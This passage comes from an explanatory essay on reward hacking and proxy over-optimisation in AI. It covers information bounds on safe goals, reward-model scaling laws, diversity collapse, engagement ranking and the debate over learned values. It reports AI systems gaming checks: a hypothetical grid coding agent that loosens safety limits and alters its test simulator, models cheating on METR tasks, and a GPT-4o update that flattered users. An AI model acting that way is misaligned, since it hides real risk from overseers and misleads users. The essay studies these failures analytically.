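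Cross and colleagues don't quantify this, but a simple case shows how the loss grows. Let m stand for meals and s for satisfaction, both at least 0, and suppose the budget allows m² + s² ≤ 100. The true value is m + 3s.

| What the agent maximises | Meals | Satisfaction | True value | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m + 3s (true value) | 3.2 | 9.5 | 31.6 | 100% |
| m + s | 7.1 | 7.1 | 28.3 | 89% |
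| 3m + s | 9.5 | 3.2 | 19.0 | 60% |
| 10m + s | 10.0 | 1.0 | 12.9 | 41% |
| m + s³/1000 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 32% |

Optimising a proxy whose exchange rate is wrong by a factor of three loses only 11% of the value, and a factor of nine loses 40%. The proxy in the last row always rises with satisfaction, yet optimising it destroys satisfaction completely, because the proxy gains almost nothing from a little more satisfaction when satisfaction is near 0. Optimisation can therefore harm a component with a tiny weight about as much as one that a subset proxy omits.

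Suppose the true value and the proxy are weighted sums of the same components, none of which can be negative, and the proxy's exchange rates between components are wrong by a factor of at most r. We can then rescale the proxy so that each of its weights is between the true weight and r times the true weight, which puts every state's proxy score between its true value and r times its true value. The state with the highest proxy score scores at least as high as the state with the highest true value, so it must have at least 1/r of that state's true value. If the exchange rates are wrong by at most a factor of three, optimising the proxy loses at most two-thirds of the achievable value.

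The restaurant loses much less than that because its frontier is curved, so each extra meal reduces satisfaction by more as the agent serves more meals. If each extra unit of meals always reduced satisfaction by one unit, so that m + s ≤ 10, an agent optimising a proxy that weighted meals slightly more than satisfaction would choose ten units of meals and no satisfaction. That state would be worth 10 and the best state 30, so the agent would lose two-thirds of the possible value. This is almost exactly the largest loss the guarantee allows when weights are wrong by slightly more than a factor of three.

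The guarantee doesn't hold if value is the product of its components. If the restaurant were worth m × s, the state with ten units of meals and no satisfaction would be worth nothing.

A trade-off proxy rarely leads to the worst feasible state. In the restaurant, the worst state has no meals and no satisfaction, so every trade-off proxy ranks it last. A trade-off proxy can be fully catastrophic only if some state on the frontier is not better in every respect than any other feasible state. Suppose the restaurant could offer only two menus, one with more meals and one with more satisfaction. Both would be on the frontier, and the one with lower true value would be the worst feasible state. Cross and colleagues describe feasible sets that allow full catastrophe as possible but not very natural. They say the same of sets that rule out even partial catastrophe, such as those where one state has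 the most of everything.

### How much information a safe goal must carry

Marklund and colleagues measure the accuracy of a proxy in bits of information about the true reward. In their model, a designer specifies a goal before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected score. The goal is *consequentialist*, meaning it scores outcomes and ignores the actions that led to them.

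Marklund and colleagues compare the result with how two other agents would do. The first chooses its policy without any information about the environment or about what people want. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little damage. The second understands its environment perfectly but pursues a goal unrelated to what people want. A superintelligent robot that maximised the output of an untrained network would rearrange the world into something people would probably find worthless. The researchers assume that the second agent does far worse than the first, and they call a result catastrophic if its expected value is below some safety threshold between those of the two agents. This is a looser use of the word than in the work on tests, since the threshold may be far above the worst possible outcome.

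One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its goal rewards few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It also changes the simulator so the code still passes. The score improves while the risk of a huge blackout grows. A designer could correct this goal once someone noticed the problem, but there may be too many possible failures to list in advance.

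The main theorem gives a lower bound on the information that a safe goal must carry:

bits ≥ (1 / attainability) × D(threshold, baseline)

The *baseline* is the average true reward from optimising an unrelated goal, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that comes up heads with a probability equal to the threshold and one with a probability equal to the baseline. With a for the threshold and b for the baseline, it is

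D(a, b) = a × log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) × log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

*Attainability* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the attainability of the most attainable outcome.

A simplified case in the paper shows where the two factors come from. Suppose every outcome is either good, with a value of 1, or bad, with a value of 0, and someone sorts the outcomes at random into a million piles. The environment will make only one pile available, and the designer must fix the goal without knowing which. Each outcome then has an attainability of one in a million. Once the agent sees which pile is available, it takes the outcome in that pile with the highest score. To do well on average, the goal must therefore score a good outcome highest in many of the piles. Information about one pile doesn't help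 with the others, so the designer needs separate information about each.

The price per pile is D. If one outcome in 1,000 is good, putting a good outcome at the top of a pile for certain takes about 10 bits, because log₂ 1,000 is about 10. Succeeding half the time is cheaper:

D(0.5, 0.001) = 0.5 × log₂ 500 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5005 ≈ 4.48 − 0.50 ≈ 4 bits.

A safety threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.001 and an attainability of one in a million therefore require about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many photographs. If the information came only from people choosing the better of two answers, it would take at least 4 million choices, because each choice conveys at most one bit. Collecting that many choices would be a large but feasible project.

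A goal with less information than the bound must fall below the threshold, but a goal with more can still fall below it if the designer uses the bits badly.

### Where the very large figures come from

Marklund and colleagues conclude that a safe goal would need a prohibitive amount of information. For the coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of everything that will happen, including users' requests, incoming data and the logs of every test. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of them in case the first choices are unattainable.

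Half a megabyte and a million terabytes can come from the same formula, with the same threshold and attainability. What differs is the baseline.

| Baseline | D | Total if attainability is one in a million | Total if attainability is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4 bits | 0.5 megabytes | 0.5 gigabytes |
| 10⁻⁹ | 14 bits | 1.7 megabytes | 1.7 gigabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 165 bits | 21 megabytes | 21 gigabytes |
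| 2^(−16 trillion) | 8 trillion bits (1 terabyte) | 1 million terabytes | 1 billion terabytes |

D grows only logarithmically as the baseline shrinks. Making the baseline a thousand times smaller adds about 5 bits, so even a baseline of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ gives a manageable total. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 14 gigabytes. That is enough to hold most of the totals in the first three rows, although training won't necessarily put the information there.

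For D to reach a terabyte per outcome, the baseline must be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. There are 2 to the power of 8 trillion possible terabyte-long records. In the simplified case, where outcomes are good or bad, D would be only half a terabyte even if just one of those records were good. A D of one terabyte therefore requires records at least twice as long, and nearly all their details must be exactly right for the outcome to be good.

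A very small baseline has some merit because, as Carlsmith argues, almost all the ways a powerful optimiser could arrange matter contain no people. But the grid's managers don't need every line of every log to be exactly as planned. Suppose only 1% of the bits in a terabyte-long record have to be right for the record to be good. The share of good records is then 2 to the power of minus 80 billion, and D falls to about 5 gigabytes. If only 1,000 bits matter, D is about 500 bits.

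The attainability figures are guesses too, and for exact records they may be far too high. If a record includes 100 events that the agent can't influence, each as unpredictable as a coin toss, no agent can bring it about with a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. Even with a baseline of 0.001, the bound would then be about 5 × 10³⁰ bits. But this would be a strange reason to call the goal unsafe, because it might not matter to anyone how those events turned out. The bound is this large only because the theorem treats what people think of one record as irrelevant to what they think of another.

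### Generalising from one outcome to another

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. An agent that learned that a day without blackouts is good would then know nothing more about the value of an otherwise identical day on which one customer switched on a kettle a minute later. The designer would have to specify the value of every outcome separately, as with the librarian's list of a million book values that follow no pattern.

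Human preferences for different outcomes aren't independent, and a reward model would be useless for new answers if they were. Marklund and colleagues recognise that assuming independence is a limitation of their theorem and leave a full treatment of generalisation to later work. They do prove a second theorem for an extreme case, in which they divide the outcomes into groups and every outcome in a group has the same reward. The agent knows the groups, so it can generalise perfectly within each one, but the rewards of different groups are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that attainability is now the chance that a capable agent could bring about some outcome in the group.

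A group is at least as attainable as any outcome in it, so grouping outcomes cannot raise the bound. How far the bound falls depends on whether the outcomes in a group are attainable in the same environments. Suppose a group has 1,000 outcomes, each attainable in one environment out of a million. If they are all attainable in the same environments, the group is attainable only in those environments, and the bound stays at 4 million bits. If each outcome is attainable in a different environment, the group is attainable in one environment out of 1,000, and the bound falls to 4,000 bits. If the group has a million outcomes, each attainable in a different environment, it is always attainable, and 4 bits are enough.

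Marklund and colleagues argue that generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem. They assume that each policy leads to one definite outcome, and that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. Under these assumptions, generalisation does not help. They defend the second assumption as an extreme form of the natural idea that similar outcomes are about equally attainable.

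The idea fits some cases better than others. Two ways of arranging the same code are probably both available or both unavailable. But a record also includes things that the environment determines, such as customers' requests and electricity use. A safe day with high demand and a safe day with low demand may belong to the same group. If demand doesn't depend on what the agent does, the agent can't choose between them, and each is attainable when the other isn't. A competent grid operator can keep the lights on in most environments, though it can hardly ever produce one exact record. Grouping could reduce the bound enormously for such outcomes.

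The bound could still be large if what people want depends on circumstances in many unrelated ways. A designer may know what a safe day looks like on today's grid but not how people would judge the strange options open to a much more capable agent. Yudkowsky's claim that value is complex means, in effect, that there are many such groups and that judgements about the familiar ones don't determine judgements about the rest. The second theorem turns this into a calculation that depends on how many groups there are and how attainable each one is, but nobody has measured either.

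The theorem also assumes that what people value is independent of what is attainable. This is doubtful, because people form many of their preferences through their experience of the world. They care about food, weather and company partly because they could always have more or less of them. If good outcomes are attainable more often than chance would suggest, a goal may need less information than the bound implies.

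### From possible proxies to probable ones

Cross and colleagues prove that bad proxies exist but say this doesn't make them likely. They call the spiked proxy "not particularly natural" and expect that the most natural proxies to pass a strict test would be well aligned with people. Their result would matter most if something, such as an adversary, were selecting a bad proxy from those that pass.

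Marklund and colleagues' information bound averages over everything people might want and every environment the agent might face. Under these assumptions, every goal with too little information falls short of the threshold in expectation, even the one that makes the best use of its information. This is a stronger conclusion than the existence of one bad proxy, but it relies on much stronger assumptions about true value. A goal that falls short in expectation can still turn out well by luck. For example, if outcomes are either good or bad and the threshold is 0.5, a goal that turns out well 49% of the time counts as catastrophic.

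In the railway example, a typical error in the proxy does little harm, even though the worst possible error destroys everything. Suppose one of the four states, picked at random, gets a random score between 0 and 1, while the other scores are correct. The agent then chooses the state with the highest score. It chooses the crash only if the crash gets the random score and that score is above 0.9, which has a probability of 2.5%. The average true value of its choice is 0.825, compared with 0.9 for a perfect proxy.

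With more states, the average gets much closer to the worst case. Suppose a junction has 20 switches, no setting is worth more than 0.9, and a random 1% of the settings, about 10,500, get random scores. Roughly 1,050 of these will score above 0.9, so the highest score will almost certainly belong to one of them. Since that score has nothing to do with true value, the agent does no better on average than if it had set the switches at random. A proxy that is correct for 99% of settings is then useless to a strong optimiser, though the setting chosen is not usually as bad as the worst one.

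Errors in a trained goal are unlikely to be this random. A network tends to give similar states similar scores, so its errors come in clusters, and a large cluster is easier for a test to find. The direction of an error also matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) examines policy gradient training, a method that makes outputs with above-average scores more likely. An output that scores below the starting average generally doesn't become more likely, so a wrong score in that range usually does no harm. It can do harm if the output resembles high-scoring ones, and so may become more likely along with them, or if the output was in fact the best available. In the railway, lowering the score for turning train 1 from 0.4 to 0.1 doesn't change where the agent ends up. A test that counts all errors equally therefore includes many harmless ones, while the dangerous errors are those that overrate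 bad states.

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe requires a *prior*, a distribution that gives the probability of each goal that training might produce. Cross and colleagues cite evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, which suggests a *simplicity prior*, under which a function's probability halves with every extra bit in its shortest program. The spiked proxy's program could contain the whole program for true value plus an instruction to find the worst state and give it the highest score. If that instruction takes 100 bits, the spiked proxy is about 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable than true value. But if true value is complex, many shorter programs may also pass the test. They would all be more probable than true value, and some may overrate states that the test rarely covers.

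A simplicity prior also depends on the programming language. Switching languages can change the length of a function's shortest program by many bits, and each extra bit halves the function's probability. If a language had a one-symbol command for the spiked proxy, that proxy would be among the most probable functions. Cross and colleagues point out that the choice of language can make a given function's probability as high or as low as one likes.

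The same problem affects Solomonoff prediction, a theory of learning that starts from a simplicity prior. Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that a common response is that priors based on different languages converge as more data come in. This helps less with proxies, because a strong optimiser may look for kinds of states that nobody has ever judged. Two priors can still disagree about those states, even if the data have brought them to agree about the kinds of states that appear in the data.

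A useful prior would therefore have to describe a particular training method, and Cross and colleagues say that a result would need a stronger assumption about the language that training implicitly uses. Researchers could also run experiments in which they train many networks on different samples of the same people's judgements, search for the states that each network scores highest, and count how often people consider those states bad.

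## What over-optimisation has done in trained AI systems

Researchers can watch a proxy fail by optimising against a reward model for as long as they like and checking the results against a better judge. These experiments, and failures in products people use, show three kinds of outcome. Sometimes a system raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the scorer, and the score stops measuring the quality of the work. Sometimes the work improves by the scorer's standard while a quality the scorer ignores gets worse. And sometimes further optimisation stops helping. The second outcome is the most direct evidence that optimising a goal can destroy what the goal leaves out.

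### A reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive, because people have to judge new answers at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this expense by replacing the judges with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. They used its scores to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Each small model then served as the proxy, and the gold model's score represented true value.

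The experiments used two methods of optimisation. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gold score then closely follows

d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n sampling, and

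d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning.

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper decline. We calculated the values in the table ourselves from the two formulas.

| Divergence, relative to the divergence at the peak | Gain left, best-of-n | Gain left, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
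| The same | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 times | −195% | 0% |

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Taken literally, both formulas imply unlimited losses, but researchers can use best-of-n sampling to test this only over a short range of divergence. Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a divergence of about 10, and reaching 20 would take more than a billion answers.

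As the number of parameters in the proxy grew, β fell smoothly, so the gold score reached a higher peak. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

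Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation leads to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If the proxy's errors had been independent and normally distributed, the gold score could have kept rising.

The gold score is a single number, so it can't show which qualities of the answers declined. The gold model is also only a stand-in for people, so the experiment leaves out any gap between people's ratings and what they want. Because the proxy and the gold model have the same architecture, they may also share some errors, and the gold score would miss any damage those errors caused. Over-optimisation against real human judgement could therefore be worse than these curves suggest.

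### Gains that stop

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a similar design with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy from 600 to 300,000, used each proxy to select from up to 8,192 answers, and recorded the highest gold score it reached.

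They also derived a ceiling on the gain. If K is the divergence and M the number of comparisons, the average gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the spread of the gold scores and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving further from the original model is therefore useless once K exceeds the term that depends on the data. That term grows very slowly. If p is 1, using 300,000 comparisons instead of 600 raises the ceiling set by the data by only about 37%.

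The measured peaks grew roughly as the formula predicts, in proportion to the square root of log M plus a constant. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

In the theory, when an optimiser uses a proxy that makes the best use of its data, the gold score levels off without declining. The proxy's score for an answer is the answer's expected gold score given the data, so the gold score the optimiser gets matches the proxy score on average. The gold score levels off because the data contain no more information about which answers are better. A trained proxy has no such guarantee, because it can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar answers. The theory also assumes, much as Marklund and colleagues do, that knowing the worth of one answer doesn't help predict the worth of another.

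Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work, so their results share the main weakness of the original experiment. Other work shows that the decline doesn't require a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a language model directly on comparisons between answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO leads to similar declines when the model moves far from where it started.

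### A score with a flaw in it

A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In a June 2026 post, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR does not consider these figures robust, but the gap between them shows how much a score can depend on whether the scorer catches cheating.

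The immediate harm here is a misleading measurement. The figures don't show that any neglected quality of the work got worse as the score rose, and METR could report a second figure by changing what counted as success. The same flaw would matter more in training, where each reward for cheating makes further cheating more likely.

### Variety after training

The closest measured parallel to Yudkowsky's imagined mind without boredom is the loss of variety in what language models write. Variety is a property of many answers together, so raters who compare two answers to one question can't tell whether the model gives everyone else the same answer. For the same reason, a reward model that scores each answer separately leaves variety out.

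Variety and the score also depend on the same limited resource, which is probability. The probabilities of a model's possible answers add up to 1, so making one answer more likely makes others less likely. If training maximised the average score without a penalty, and one answer scored highest, the model would eventually give that answer every time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the same result for omitted components in general.

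Raters' tastes may speed up the process. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a *base model*, one trained only to predict text, gave it a higher probability. The researchers call this *typicality bias* and write the reward for an answer as its true usefulness plus α × log π, where π is the answer's probability under the base model. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. But two equally correct answers may differ in clarity or tone, so part of this effect could reflect quality rather than familiarity.

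Suppose training maximises this reward with a KL penalty of strength β. If several answers are equally useful, the trained model gives each with probability proportional to π raised to the power 1 + α/β. For example, a base model might tell one of two equally good jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%. If β equals α, the power is 2 and the first joke's share rises to 69%. If β is a tenth of α, the power is 11 and the share rises to 99%. A mild preference for the familiar joke then almost eliminates the other, even though no rater wanted that.

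Zhang and colleagues measured variety in poems written by successive versions of an open model, Tulu 3. Their score is based on how much the poems differ in meaning and has a maximum of 100%. The base model scored 45.4%. *Supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, reduced the score to 20.8%, and preference training then reduced it to 10.8%.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports similar measurements on Olmo 3, another open model, across 15 tasks including summaries, mathematics, programming and stories. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, while the Instruct version answers directly. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage of post-training.

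| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (poems) | 46% | 24% |
| Olmo 3 Think (15 tasks) | 38% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (15 tasks) | 62% | 39% |

In all three cases, more than half of the loss came before preference training began. The theory of typicality bias doesn't explain this earlier loss, because imitating examples involves no ratings. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think lost so much variety at this stage because its examples came from only two other models. Instruct began fine-tuning from the already narrowed Think model, but it learned from a broader set of examples and typically regained about 40% of the lost variety. Preference training then reduced variety further, most in Tulu and Instruct.

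Other studies disagree about when models lose variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites one in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. It also cites a study that traced a recurring pattern in one model's fiction, involving lighthouses and characters named Elias, to 3,053 stories in the training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that fine-tuned models can be more varied than the data they are meant to match. How varied a model's output is therefore seems to depend heavily on the training examples, and preference ratings can't explain the whole loss.

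Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce variety. Some versions of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics, programming and instruction-following tasks. They kept 93% of the base model's variety on average and nearly all of it on stories, but their stories were no better than the base model's. The training didn't reward good stories, so it put little pressure on the model to change how it wrote them.

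### Better stories and fewer of them

Losing variety is only harmful if the lost answers were worth having. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each story-writing prompt and estimated that they amounted to 6.9 distinct stories for the base model and about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. A language model acting as judge still preferred the finished models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time, but it compared stories individually, so it could not penalise repetition.

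The finished Think model also used more varied wording than the base model, but its stories were more alike in meaning. A reader might be pleased with a single story but would notice the similarity after reading many of them.

Some of the base model's variety consists of mistakes. On six tasks whose answers a program could check, Karouzos and colleagues compared the variety of all answers with the variety of the correct ones. In a test of following detailed instructions, 83% of the loss of variety remained when they counted only correct answers. In one programming test, only 38% remained, so most of the loss there came from removing errors. They did not make this comparison for stories, so some of the 6.9 distinct stories may have been incoherent.

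In mathematics, a model may even have to lose variety to become reliable. On a set of school problems, the base model was right 56% of the time and Think 93%. Think's 16 answers to a problem had become nearly identical in meaning, which would probably suit a pupil checking one sum.

### Similarity between different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth.

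For comparison, random pairs of answers to different requests had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, though Jiang and colleagues say this figure only indicates the scale and isn't a proper baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Of these pairs, 20% to 32% had similarities above 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in a similar style. But pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so this doesn't explain all of the similarity.

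The critics also examined the study's main example, a request for a metaphor about time. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river. They agree that these answers are highly concentrated, but time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Neither study collected answers from people, who may also think of rivers first. The comparisons between models also can't show that optimisation reduced variety, because they don't include measurements from before the training.

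Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to judge each answer or pair of answers. Reward models' scores matched the human ratings less well when the judges disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. A single score meant to represent everyone's taste may therefore be less accurate where tastes differ.

### Variety that a prompt can restore

A model that tells one joke when asked for a joke may still be able to produce many others. Zhang and colleagues found that asking Tulu for five answers with their probabilities kept the variety of its poems at around 30% after preference training, about two-thirds of the base model's level. In a separate test, people rated how different pairs of jokes were on a scale from 1 to 4. The average rose from 1.83 with ordinary requests to 3.01 with this method.

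Asking for probabilities may be unnecessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the method does about as well as asking for a full list of answers, or worse. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when people use a model can't solve the problem alone, but they tested a different change, which was to stop Think from writing out its reasoning. This made its answers less accurate and rarely more varied.

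These prompts work, which weakens the parallel with the mind without boredom. A user who is tired of river metaphors can ask for five more metaphors, while that mind leaves nobody to ask for anything else. But most people accept the first answer, so a large loss of variety in a model's default answers could still make published writing more uniform.

### Attention and approval

On social media, the proxy is often engagement, meaning the clicks, likes and replies a post attracts. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS Nexus*, Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for users with the most recent posts from the accounts those users followed. The ranking showed more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users reported that these posts made them feel worse about the other side. Users also did not prefer the political posts it chose over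 the most recent ones.

This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content platform, but with real users and a comparison feed that nobody had optimised for engagement. The study recorded people's immediate reactions to posts, so it doesn't show how the ranking affected their wellbeing over months or years. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced the hostility, but it may have shown people fewer opposing views. Stated preferences were thus a better proxy than engagement, but they still left something out.

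OpenAI encountered a similar problem with approval ratings. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably *sycophantic*, so that it flattered users and endorsed what they said even when they were wrong. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model had done well in the company's standard evaluations, and users in a small test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

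Here approval probably rose while honesty fell, and the usual measures did not reveal the problem because they also reflected what users liked. But the update combined several changes, and OpenAI explained it only afterwards, so its account is weaker evidence about causes than a controlled experiment. Restoring the previous version was quick and easy once people had complained.

### Mild failures and stronger optimisers

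As Marklund and colleagues observe, most recorded cases of AI systems exploiting a faulty objective have been benign, and designers could typically solve the problem by changing the objective. Their observation covers the literature up to early 2026, and only failures that somebody noticed, which are likely to be easier to correct than those nobody noticed.

Designers can also keep replacing the proxy. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model trained for each, would add β × d × log k to the final gold score if α and β stayed the same. At the distance where a single round reaches its peak, two rounds would give 1.7 times the gain and four rounds 2.4 times. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports diminishing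 gains from repeated retraining on new human feedback. The method depends on people judging the new answers correctly, which becomes harder as the answers go beyond what they understand.

Marklund and colleagues expect catastrophe only from extraordinarily competent agents, so in their view today's mild failures are not reassuring. Someone who believes that faulty proxies will never do more than moderate harm would also expect mild failures today, so the record so far does little to settle the disagreement.

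The evidence is mixed on whether over-optimisation gets worse as models become larger or more capable. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a comparison in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion when both learned directly from preferences. It also cites experiments in which more capable agents often exploited faulty rewards, reaching higher proxy scores and lower true rewards than less capable ones. A larger model may better capture what the designers meant, but it may also be better at finding answers that score well without matching that intent.

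No trend among these systems would directly test the extreme case, in which an optimiser controls the resources that the omitted components depend on and nobody can reverse its effects. The language models in these experiments only wrote text, so training could make their stories repetitive but couldn't take away anything other writers needed. Twitter's algorithm controlled more, but only what appeared in a feed, and users could stop reading. In each case people could also compare the result with an earlier version or an alternative and switch back. No one could safely run an experiment on the extreme case.

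## Whether fragile value makes advanced AI dangerous

The case for worrying about advanced AI depends on how closely the mathematical models resemble systems that people might build. The models assume that the system's goal contains a definite error, that the system controls everything it needs, and that nobody can stop it. Critics have questioned all three assumptions, and some add that a future shaped by the wrong goal could still keep much of its value.

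### Goals learned from examples

Yudkowsky's examples of fragile value each leave something out entirely, such as boredom or consciousness. In 2019 Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued that these examples assume someone writes a description of a good future by hand and forgets an item. Grace compares this with describing a face in words. The writer might forget to mention nostrils, but a network trained on photographs is unlikely to leave them out, and most of its faces look like faces even if they are slightly off. She expects that a network trained on many examples of human flourishing would likewise get much closer than a written description. She also suspects that a written description could be quite good if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years.

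One reply in the discussion of her essay is that "close" means nothing without a way to measure distance. A photograph of a sleeping man hardly differs, pixel by pixel, from one of a dead man. A network might likewise store two ideas of flourishing almost identically, although people would find one wonderful and the other horrifying. Their closeness inside the network wouldn't help if a strong optimiser pursued the wrong one.

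But machine learning is good at discovering which differences matter. Simple rules for recognising speech or objects are fragile too, yet trained networks now recognise both well. The commenter who raised the problem of distance accepted that a network with rich enough data could learn roughly the human concept of a tree, but he didn't expect the same for values. People disagree about values more than they disagree about which things are trees, and what someone values depends partly on what they would choose in situations that never arise.

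Behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of what people value. A man who says he wants to stop smoking and then lights a cigarette may value smoking more than he admits, or he may value quitting but lack willpower. A network that learns from his behaviour has to assume which actions are mistakes, and a wrong assumption could affect every judgement it makes about people like him.

Part of this disagreement is about the standard of proof. Grace predicts how trained systems will probably turn out. Her critic wants a way to check a particular system before anyone relies on it, as an engineer would want to simulate the world's largest bridge instead of extrapolating from smaller ones. Someone can accept her prediction and still think a good chance of success isn't enough.

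We can test the comparison with faces by searching for the input that a network scores highest. When people freely adjust an image to make part of a network respond as strongly as possible, they tend to get noise and fine patterns that look like nothing in particular. An image generator asked for the most cat-like picture possible draws a recognisable cat, which is much more reassuring. Carlsmith leans towards the search as the better test, though he thinks the question is unclear. He notes that people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them either. The search suggests that a network can represent ordinary faces well and still be very wrong about the most face-like thing possible. Grace's comparison therefore supports trusting learned values in familiar cases more than it supports maximising them.

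### Knowing what people value

Language models have since provided more evidence about learned values. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett considers whether GPT-4's behaviour should change the views of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. GPT-4 seemed to follow instructions and respect moral limits fairly well. Barnett argues that designers now have an explicit and easy way to judge outcomes. They can describe an outcome to the model, get a judgement close to an average person's, and use it in training instead of a cruder proxy. He stresses that he isn't accusing MIRI of having thought that AIs wouldn't understand human values.

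GPT-4 is also evidence about how complex human values are, because what it has learned about them must take up less space than the whole model. One commenter adds that Yudkowsky traces human values to the genome, which would limit their complexity. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 0.75 gigabytes at two bits each. This limit covers only what people inherit, not what upbringing and culture add. But it suggests that human values could be far too complex to write out by hand and still fit easily inside a large network.

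Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at MIRI, replied that he had never thought understanding ethics was the hard part. He recalls predicting in late 2021 or early 2022 that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. He thinks choosing something worth optimising is less than a fifth of the alignment problem, and most of the difficulty is getting an AI to pursue it. Understanding what people value doesn't guarantee acting in their interests, since a confidence trickster may understand exactly what his victims care about and use that knowledge to rob them.

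Barnett replies that good behaviour is some evidence of good motives. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he accepts that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it, but he finds this less plausible than the simpler explanation that its moral training generalised naturally, as it might in a person. He adds that even if GPT-4 is easy to align, it doesn't immediately follow that AIs smarter than humans will be. Carlsmith gives another reason to expect some connection between understanding a value and caring about it. Natural selection could not make people want to spread their genes as such, because for most of human history nobody had the concept of a gene. AI developers start with a model that already understands helpfulness and honesty, so they can more easily train it to care about them.

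Barnett and his critics also seem to mean different things by "human values". A model can learn from text what people say is right when asked. MIRI's researchers are usually concerned with what people would want if they knew much more and had reflected much longer, which nobody can look up. The difference may matter a great deal in deciding how to use a galaxy, though it hardly matters in deciding whether to call an ambulance.

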